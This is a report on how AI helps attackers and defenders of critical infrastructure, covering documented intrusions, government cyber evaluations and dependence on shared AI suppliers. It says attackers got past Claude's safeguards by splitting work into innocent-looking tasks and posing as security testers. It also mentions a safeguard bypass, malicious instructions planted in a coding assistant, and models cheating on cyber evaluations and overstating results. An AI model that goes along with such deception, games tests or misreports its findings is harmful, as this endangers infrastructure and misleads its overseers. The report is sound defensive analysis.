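Intruders now use AI to attack infrastructure operators. In the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, they broke into office networks, including a water utility's. No public account of these cases reports a loss of power, water or hospital care.

### What AI makes easier

Breaking into an office network takes a lot of skilled but repetitive work. The intruder has to learn which systems the organisation runs, find a weakness in one of them, collect passwords, move on to other machines and sort through the data they find. Most of these steps give quick, clear feedback, such as whether a password works. AI agents do well at this kind of trial and error and can work on many targets at once. Language models also write convincing e-mails and repair attack software that fails.

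Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3 per cent of accounts, was producing malware and other attack tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only people whom one company caught, so it is a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

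A well-run utility separates its control network from its office network, so an intruder who wants to damage equipment must first find a way across. The intruder must then know what each controller does, how the physical process will respond, and which safety devices and staff will intervene. Trial and error is risky because a failed attempt can alert the control room. The attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent months inside the power companies' networks. Crews restored power within hours by operating switches manually.

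*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older paper from Georgetown University's CSET, predicted that modelling an industrial process with machine learning might help advanced attackers fail less often but would do little for less skilled ones. The prediction about less skilled attackers looks weaker now that language models can explain industrial equipment to a novice.

Separating office networks from the networks that control equipment protects some services better than others. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel supplier, and the company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Separation protects hospitals even less, because staff need records and test results to treat patients. The 2024 attack on the Ascension hospital chain disrupted emergency care by cutting off staff access to those records.

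### From espionage to a water utility

The main documented intrusions involved human attackers, unlike the Medicare portal incident, which apparently did not. The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes an espionage operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

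The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. People still chose the targets and decided which data to take. The model saved the group labour, but most of the tools were standard open-source ones.

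Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic both made the model and investigated the case. Critics cited by Digital Health Insights objected that the company had published too few technical details for anyone else to verify its account. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the share of the work done by AI, and Anthropic does not estimate how many break-ins the same group would have managed without it. The account describes theft of information but no attempt to disrupt a service.

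In an earlier case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, attackers tried to extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree*. Ordinary ransomware halts a hospital's work by encrypting its files, but these attackers threatened to expose stolen data instead. A leak can harm patients for years, though the hospital can keep treating them.

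An intruder who broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 came closer to physical equipment. The intruder, who is still unidentified, had help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's materials, and Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly AI-written scripts, to reconstruct the attack on the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area.

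According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder got into the utility's office network in January and had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. While mapping the network, Claude identified one server as a link to the control systems, rated it a valuable target and looked for ways in. Its automated attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems.

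Dragos concluded that the AI had added no new industrial capability, because the techniques were already public and the weaknesses familiar. But the AI identified the industrial link within hours and pointed it out to someone with no evident knowledge of such systems. Utilities can probably rely less on intruders failing to understand what they have found. Dragos also argues that prevention alone is no longer enough, but it sells monitoring and so has a commercial interest in that claim. Its view that public fears of autonomous attacks on infrastructure have run ahead of the evidence deserves more weight because it serves that interest less.

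By September 2026 the methods of the espionage campaign had spread to criminals, political activists and lone individuals, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not confirm the claim or give the number of chargers. The risk to the grid would depend on that number, as it does with household batteries that share the same software.

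None of these intrusions involved Anthropic's strongest models, so attackers with stronger models could presumably do more. Anthropic also sees only misuse of its own products. An intruder who runs a freely downloadable model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company.

### Tests on simulated industrial networks

Tests can show what a model can do before anyone misuses it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two simulated networks for this purpose. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology.

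AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model took over the office network in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete the industrial test, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure revealed little about its industrial skills. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed the office network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. These rates are rough estimates, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent.

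Both networks are easier targets than a well-run utility. The test starts after the intruder has got in, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes individual scores harder to interpret.

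AISI separately tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach tasks of nearly three hours after a year at the slower rate and almost six hours at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of their abilities.

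Models have continued to improve. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

A developer can ban an attacker from its service but cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. AISI found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer gap held, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jump.

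### Official assessments and the open letter

*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers' work. The agency expects their aims to stay the same. It also says that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report by the London think tank RUSI on a June 2026 speech. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent. The headline of the agency's November announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, omits "likely" and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

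The same month as the speech, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement. They wrote that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months, but gave no cases or figures to support that timescale. They warned that delays in updating software are especially risky for operational systems. They advised removing unnecessary connections, replacing unsupported equipment, restricting access and practising for a breach, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

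More than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wrote that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and they named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. They called on governments to fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and on AI companies to provide model access, training and "significant funding". The letter gives no sum or deadline, and no signatory pledges money in it.

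Many of the signatories stand to gain if others follow the advice. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the security company CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard among them, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) adds banks and insurers. AI developers and security companies would sell more products, while insurers and card networks would pay for fewer breaches. Some of the developers also make the models that attackers use. These interests don't make the warning wrong, and agencies with nothing to sell had already given a similar one. But they do make the lack of a funding pledge more noticeable, since organizations such as rural hospitals need money to pay for staff.

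### Two days to attack, ninety to repair

Software makers usually publish a fix when they disclose a flaw, but attackers can study the fix to work out how to exploit systems that haven't installed it. By May 2025 the time from disclosure to exploitation had shrunk to days, according to the NCSC.

Suppose that attackers need two days and a utility installs updates every 90 days. In the worst case, the disclosure comes just after an update and attackers can use the flaw for 88 days. If disclosures arrive at random times, the wait for the next update is equally likely to be any length from zero to 90 days, and only the part beyond the first two days counts. The average exposure in days is then

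(T − e)² ÷ 2T

where T is the interval between updates and e is the time attackers need, as long as T is longer than e. For this utility the answer is 88² ÷ 180, or about 43 days.

| Time between updates | Average exposure if attackers need 2 days | Average exposure if attackers need 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 43 days | 44.5 days |
| 30 days | 13 days | 14.5 days |
| 7 days | 1.8 days | 3 days |
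| 1 day | None | 3 hours |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from two days to 12 hours, the exposure of a utility that updates quarterly rises by only about 3 per cent, because it was already open to attack for most of the cycle. For an organisation that updates weekly, exposure rises by nearly 70 per cent. Moving from quarterly to monthly updates would cut the utility's exposure by 30 days per flaw, far more than faster attackers could ever add.

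A utility that is slow to install updates has more to fear from the number of flaws. If four serious flaws a year affect its equipment, one is open to attack about half the time. If forty do, nearly five are open at any time, on average. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave" of urgent updates (OECD, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation*, 2026). An attacker may also use AI to find a flaw before the manufacturer does, in which case there is no update to install.

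An unfixed security flaw does harm only if someone exploits it. For example, a team that can attack five utilities a month will leave most of a hundred vulnerable ones alone, but the same team with AI agents might try them all. Small utilities that were safe because attackers had no time for them could then be attacked.

AI can also reduce the time operators take to test and install an update, for example by helping staff with the testing, but they must still stop a turbine while its controller restarts. The open letter recommends other protective measures for systems that operators cannot update without disrupting essential services. The simplest is often to disconnect the controller from the office network.

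### What defenders gain

Defenders using the same models have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their own systems openly and at length, and one repair by a software maker can protect every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) notes that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Software makers could then fix them before criminals found them. AISI staff also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

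AI can also help defenders rehearse for attacks. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built an agent on Claude that turns a written description of an attack into a working re-enactment, which defenders can run to test their protection. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports a test on a simulated water treatment plant, in which the agent helped the researchers rebuild an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. The laboratory estimates that this usually takes weeks, but it did not time a human team for comparison. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the test used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But an attacker with the same written description could build a similar agent.

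A mathematical proof can establish that a piece of software is free of a whole class of flaws, whereas a search for flaws may always miss some. A separate program can check every step of the proof. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years, and verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI could reduce this effort by drafting the proofs. Nobody would have to trust the model that wrote them, because the checking program rejects faulty proofs.

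Each proof covers a particular property under particular conditions, such as the absence of memory errors for inputs up to a set size. Such a proof does not stop an intruder with a stolen password. A utility also benefits only once its supplier builds the verified software into a product and the utility installs it.

AI may favour defenders of modern software but attackers of old equipment, because a browser can install a fix overnight while a pump controller may have to wait until the next planned shutdown. INL argues that digital defences alone can protect a system only up to a point. If so, physical limits, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, become more valuable as AI improves.

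### Passwords and old equipment

Sceptics think attention to AI distracts operators from simpler problems. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline got in with one leaked password, on an account that didn't require a second form of authentication. In 2024, 28 per cent of the British public sector's computer systems counted as "risky legacy" technology, according to Parliament's science office, POST. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that firms still need to improve basic security practices.

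Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, accepts much of this. He said in November 2026 that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He said AI lets attackers find and exploit, on a much larger scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. The sceptics can also point to Horne's figure that hostile states are behind 75 per cent of cyber attacks on British infrastructure, since states can already hire people with the skills that AI supplies. However, the espionage campaign suggests that states also use AI to save labour.

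The disagreement is partly about what "matters more" means, because a weak password and an AI system that exploits it can both be necessary for the same break-in. Suppose 200 of 1,000 utilities lack basic protection, and each year attackers break into 10 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the other 800, or 28 utilities in all. If AI triples the rate among the weak utilities and doesn't change it among the others, the total rises by 40 to 68. Bringing the 200 up to the standard of the rest would prevent 58 of those 68 break-ins. In this example, the sceptics would be right that basic protection is the remedy, but they would underestimate how much more urgent AI has made it.

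They would also be wrong about the remedy if break-ins rose sharply among the 800 well-protected utilities too. Comparing the two groups over time would be a better test than counting "AI attacks", because investigators often cannot tell whether an attack involved AI. The comparison would require data on how each intruder got in, how long the flaw had been public, and whether the intruder reached the control systems.

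Experiments could settle other parts of the dispute sooner. AISI plans to test models on networks with active defences. Regular success on a defended industrial network would be strong evidence against the sceptics, while repeated failure would support them, at least for the models tested. Another experiment could give novices an industrial simulator, let half of them use AI, and count how many in each group disturb the process. This would directly test whether AI still mainly helps skilled attackers. The most useful measurement for defenders would be whether utilities with AI tools install fixes sooner than similar utilities without them.

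The agencies' June 2026 forecast spoke of months, so it can also be tested. If successful attacks on operators have not risen by the end of 2027, despite the large number of newly found flaws, either the forecast was premature or defenders used their time well. Distinguishing between the two would require data on how quickly operators fixed those flaws.

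## Dependence on shared models and suppliers

A fault at one supplier, whether deliberate or accidental, can stop hundreds of operators on the same morning, whereas an intruder usually has to break into them one at a time. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many services at once because they share a component. The component may be a program, a data centre, an AI model or, as in June 2026, a government's permission to use a model.

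### Ten hospitals and one provider

Suppose ten hospitals in a region rely on AI to read emergency scans, and each turns ambulances away when its system is down. Each system is down on 1 per cent of days, or three to four days a year. If the systems are separate and their outages unrelated, the chance that all ten are down on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten depend on one provider that is down equally often, they all turn ambulances away on the same three or four days a year.

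Total downtime is about 36 hospital-days a year in both cases, but the region can cope with scattered outages much more easily than with simultaneous ones. If it can absorb the patients of two hospitals but not of three, the middle column of the table matters most.

| Arrangement | At least one hospital down | Three or more down | All ten down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 35 days a year | One day in 24 years | Practically never |
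| Separate systems with one small shared component | 32 days a year | One day in 2.5 years | One day in 2.7 years |
| Two providers, five hospitals each | 7 days a year | 7 days a year | One day in 27 years |
| One provider | 3 to 4 days a year | 3 to 4 days a year | 3 to 4 days a year |

In the second row, the hospitals have different AI systems, but staff at all ten log in through the same outside service, which causes a tenth of each hospital's downtime. All ten are down together on 0.1 per cent of days. Reliability engineers call the shared portion of downtime the beta factor, and even a small beta factor accounts for nearly all the large failures. A hospital that counts only its AI suppliers would therefore overestimate its independence.

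Using two providers makes a total failure rare but doubles the number of days on which half the region's hospitals are down. This region cannot cope with three closures, so two providers would be worse than one unless each hospital could switch to the other during an outage.

The table assumes that every outage lasts one day and affects all of a provider's customers, and that a shared provider is no more reliable than a hospital's own system. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a large provider can afford engineers whom a single hospital cannot. If the provider were down on only 0.1 per cent of days, the region would lose fewer than four hospital-days a year, and all ten hospitals would lose service together about one day every 2.7 years. Many regions would accept that if they had a plan for such days. But attackers have more reason to target a provider that serves ten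 hospitals, so its failure rate may not stay low.

Hospitals that use the same model can make the same mistakes, and neighbouring grids can share a forecast error. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites a NIST warning about such "algorithmic monoculture". A few companies build the large models behind most AI products, and their training data overlap substantially. If a hospital buys a second product to check the first, both may run on the same model or on two models with the same weaknesses.

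Attackers can also exploit a shared supplier. In July 2025 someone inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. According to ARI, only a syntax error kept the instructions from running.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-known recent common-mode failure in infrastructure was caused by an ordinary software error, not an AI error. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to software that watches Windows computers for intruders. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data when there were only 20. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

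CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Hospitals postponed operations, many family doctors in England lost access to patient records, and American Social Security offices closed to the public for the day. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later counted disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe. CrowdStrike disputed the count because the researchers had not confirmed that those hospitals used its software.

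CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to recognise malicious programs, but the fault was in ordinary code. The incident is relevant to AI because AI suppliers also send updates to many customers at once. It affected an airline in Atlanta and a doctor's surgery in Leeds, whose only operational connection was a shared supplier. The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, so a product with a modest market share can cause widespread disruption if its customers are mostly large organisations.

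The incident is a poorer guide to how long an AI failure would last. Recovery could be much faster, because many AI services run on the supplier's own computers, where engineers can restore the previous version for everyone without visiting any hospitals. But detection could be much slower, because a misread laboratory value, as in the example of the faulty sepsis update, is less obvious than a crashed computer. One incident also doesn't show how often AI suppliers will fail.

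### Dependence in both directions

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is making this kind of dependence deeper and harder to undo. In 2024 they examined the risks of concentrating essential systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they write that several large outages have since demonstrated those risks. They now see AI spreading through infrastructure in a similar way, with investment again concentrated in a few companies.

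Operators of electricity, transport and communications networks increasingly need AI for their core work, and AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure in one can therefore spread to the other and back. For example, a storm might black out a region whose grid company uses an AI assistant to plan the order in which it restores power. If the assistant runs in a data centre inside the blacked-out area, it will stop when the backup fuel runs out, perhaps before the company has finished. Grid companies already keep some power plants that can start without outside electricity, and an assistant used for restoration would similarly need to be able to run without the grid.

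ARI describes several weak points in how AI data centres and other infrastructure depend on each other. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and the large transformers that supply them can take months or years to replace. Fibre-optic cables often follow the same routes as power lines and roads, so one storm or construction accident can disrupt all three. If a data centre's cables are cut, a hospital can't use its services even if the data centre has plenty of fuel. Data centres can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it at the same time, as they have in Virginia.

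ARI warns that losing 0.1 per cent of data packets can stall the training of a model. This matters less for operators such as hospitals, which use already trained models. However, data centres are exposed to physical attack, as when Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

Pendleton and colleagues' second claim is that reversing course will become prohibitively expensive. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to intervene when it fails. Suppose a utility has 40 employees who can run its control room without AI. If a tenth of them leave each year and the utility trains no replacements, about 14 will remain after ten years. In the first year, the utility could switch off the AI by changing the shift rota, but by the tenth it would need a long training programme and might have nobody with the time to teach it.

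Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating security problems they have struggled with ever since. The comparison is apt. Remote monitoring has brought utilities large benefits, so connecting was not necessarily a mistake, but the comparison suggests that they should have separated their control networks from the start, when doing so was cheaper. Pendleton and colleagues draw much the same lesson for AI. They want operators to build in resilience now, while companies are still investing heavily, and do not ask them to stop using AI.

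How quickly reliance on AI will become harder to reverse is uncertain. If several companies offer similar models, operators may find it easy to switch between them, and competition could keep that option open. But switching suppliers does not bring back staff who have left. The argument is therefore strongest where AI takes over people's work, and weaker where it replaces older software that the operator could reinstall.

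Bob Kolasky, one of the paper's three authors, had already called for tests of whether a failure in one part of the AI supply chain would spread to the rest. In *From Code to Concrete*, he argues that earlier technology outages showed how poorly people understand the possible extent of such failures. He is an executive at Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk services, so he has a commercial interest in more of this work. Even so, such a test would show what proportion of an operator's services would stop if a given supplier did, a figure missing from most discussions of shared AI.

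### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included the company's own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

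The order was aimed at foreigners and did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Presumably it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and this had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. The company argued that other available models could find them too, and that recalling products over such narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry if it became the general standard. This account comes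 from a company defending its own product. Anthropic did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later added that the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company introduced new safeguards against the method, and the government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. This ended a standoff that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts at 18 days. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. Anthropic announced that it had clearance to supply Mythos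 5 to American organisations.

That difference mattered to infrastructure operators abroad. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). They included health care, communications, power and water organisations. No public account attributes a blackout or hospital closure to the episode. As far as is known, the operators lost a tool for defence, which a utility can do without for 18 days more easily than a tool that runs its pumps. Attackers using other models, however, could continue during that time.

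### The "trusted partners" proposal

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users, according to three diplomatic sources quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

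French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also appealed to mutual interest, pointing out that American and European financial systems are interconnected. Both statements appear in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). On the last day of the summit, Macron was still speaking of progress in the coming weeks, so the scheme was still only a proposal. The export controls ended two weeks later, which removed the most urgent reason for it.

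Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that Paris saw a danger both in attackers using strong AI models and in withholding those models from allies who needed them to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. This is an analyst's interpretation, though it fits Macron's public remarks.

Such a scheme would also have to specify who could withdraw a partner's status and how much notice they would have to give. If the US government could withdraw it overnight, a hospital in Lyon would be little safer than before. A guaranteed notice period of, say, 90 days would at least give the hospital time to move to another model and retrain staff.

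### Why importing countries worry

Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told the Associated Press that the cut-off showed countries without access to advanced models "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). He described a general anxiety in Europe about relying on other countries for strategic infrastructure. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that his country should "build out and diversify".

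A second supplier is the usual precaution against outages, but a government order can cut off both suppliers at once. Suppose a French utility uses two American AI services, each down on 1 per cent of days for unrelated reasons. Both would be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If Washington suspended foreign access to both services for 18 days once a decade, the utility would lose both on an average of 1.8 days a year, about 50 times as often. The once-a-decade rate is illustrative, as there has been only one such order, and it covered one company. But pressure on two suppliers at once is plausible, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

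The utility's engineers also cannot repair this kind of outage, and its own government can only negotiate. The possibility of another order gives Washington leverage in disputes unrelated to AI, even if it never issues one. Macron's argument suggests this leverage is limited, because each use would encourage customers to buy elsewhere.

The worry can be overstated. The June order left Anthropic's less capable models running, so an operator that had tested one of them as a substitute could have kept working with somewhat worse results. Countries also depend on foreign suppliers for fuel, medicines and ordinary software, and they manage those risks with stocks, contracts and alternatives. AI is harder to stockpile than fuel, but an operator can download some models and run them on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. The operator then needs suitable chips and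 staff, and the model is usually somewhat less capable than the best ones.

Governments are also trying to build alternatives. Canada announced a plan in June to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and the European Commission has proposed laws to strengthen the EU's own cloud, AI and chip industries. Aidan Gomez promotes local ownership of models, data and computing, which his Canadian AI company, Cohere, sells. A domestic model would protect hospitals against a foreign order, but not against common-mode failure if every hospital in the country adopted the same one.

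### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

If many services depend on AI, governments could treat the companies that supply it as critical infrastructure too. ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. The proposed sector would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

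ARI argues that AI meets all four criteria that CISA proposed in 2021 for designating a new sector. The sector should be a coherent group with a common function, its disruption should have debilitating effects, existing rules should be inadequate to manage its risks, and it should benefit from the coordination that designation brings. ARI's main reasons are that many services rely on a few models and that no agency oversees the risks of the whole industry.

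Designating AI as critical infrastructure would bring practical help. Matt Hayden, a former senior homeland security official, told CyberScoop that designation marks an industry as part of a function on which the population and economy depend. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the industry can then get federal services such as incident response, security software and current threat intelligence, often for free. ARI also expects AI companies to come under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Hospitals and utilities might benefit most from a lead agency that could find out which of them rely on the same model, since no single operator can see this.

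The case against a separate sector for AI starts with the Biden administration's decision in 2024 not to create sectors for space systems or the bioeconomy, the industries that work with biological materials. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that AI, unlike space, has no adequate regulator, and that it faces unusual threats such as poisoned training data and model theft.

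This reply only partly succeeds. AI is embedded in other sectors at least as widely as space is, so the officials' reasoning about space seems to apply to AI too. Some of the threats on ARI's list also fit the consequence test poorly. A thief who copies a model may harm national security and the developer's profits, but the original keeps working, so hospitals that use it don't lose service. Concentration is the better argument because it directly affects how many services would fail together.

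Hayden expects frontier models to be covered eventually, but perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. That would avoid some duplication, since data centres and software companies already have federal contacts. He notes that similar claims to special status have been made for space and cloud computing, and he predicts a turf war over who would lead on AI security. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken more prominent roles under the Trump administration.

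Designation would not have prevented the June cut-off, which was the government's own decision. It might have made that decision better informed if the Commerce Department had asked a lead agency which hospitals and utilities used the two models, and the agency had been able to answer.

AI was still not a designated critical infrastructure sector in the United States when Johnson's article appeared in August 2026. By November the White House had a new AI task force that did not include CISA. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without the agency, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.

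## What governments already ask of operators

CISA's absence from the task force matters because the agency helped write some of the most detailed official advice on using AI with industrial equipment. That advice is voluntary. The EU AI Act will impose duties backed by fines, but not until December 2027 for most infrastructure. The US president issued two relevant orders in 2026, but neither contains guidance for operators on using AI safely.

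### The joint guidance on operational technology

CISA published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and it rests on four principles:

- Understand AI, including how it can fail and how a supplier should build and maintain it securely.
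- Consider whether a particular use is worthwhile, what happens to the plant's data and what the supplier must disclose.
- Set up governance, so that named people are accountable and the AI goes through proper testing before use.
- Build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

The agencies list ten risks, including model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. If a utility replaces its pumps with larger ones, a model trained on the old pumps will misjudge how long a tank takes to fill, even though the software reports no error. Another risk is that someone manipulates an AI system's data or software so that equipment bypasses a safety measure. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

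Unlike the American schemes of 2024, the guidance lists dependence on AI as a separate risk. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, warn that staff may miss safety information if the AI misses it, and may forget how to run equipment by hand. But their risk table lists only staff education as a remedy for dependence, and they do not suggest how often a shift should practise without the AI.

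The governments' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. One reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer, though this reason has weakened as models have improved since 2025. A conventional cut-off switch is still the better tool because a safety device must also respond on time and in the same way whenever conditions are the same, and language models usually have some randomness built in.

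The agencies hold humans responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They don't specify which humans, but expect each operator to agree on roles with its AI developer and equipment suppliers. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They ask operators to decide beforehand how bad the AI's output must get before the process switches back, and to explain in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI.

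### Applying the guidance to a set of pumps

Suppose a water company pumps water to a tank above a town. An ordinary controller starts the pumps whenever the water level falls below a set point. The company wants AI to choose the pumping hours instead, so it can buy electricity when the price is low.

The agencies advise operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. If a simple timer would save 75 euros a day and the AI would save 90, the AI adds only 15 euros a day, or about 5,500 a year. That may not cover the cost of testing and monitoring it and keeping staff in practice.

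If the company goes ahead, it should ask whether the model can run on site without a constant internet connection. The contract should let the company switch off AI features and require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can act improperly. The company should first test the AI on separate equipment, perhaps in a simulation and then on real controllers not connected to the town's supply, before using it on the working pumps.

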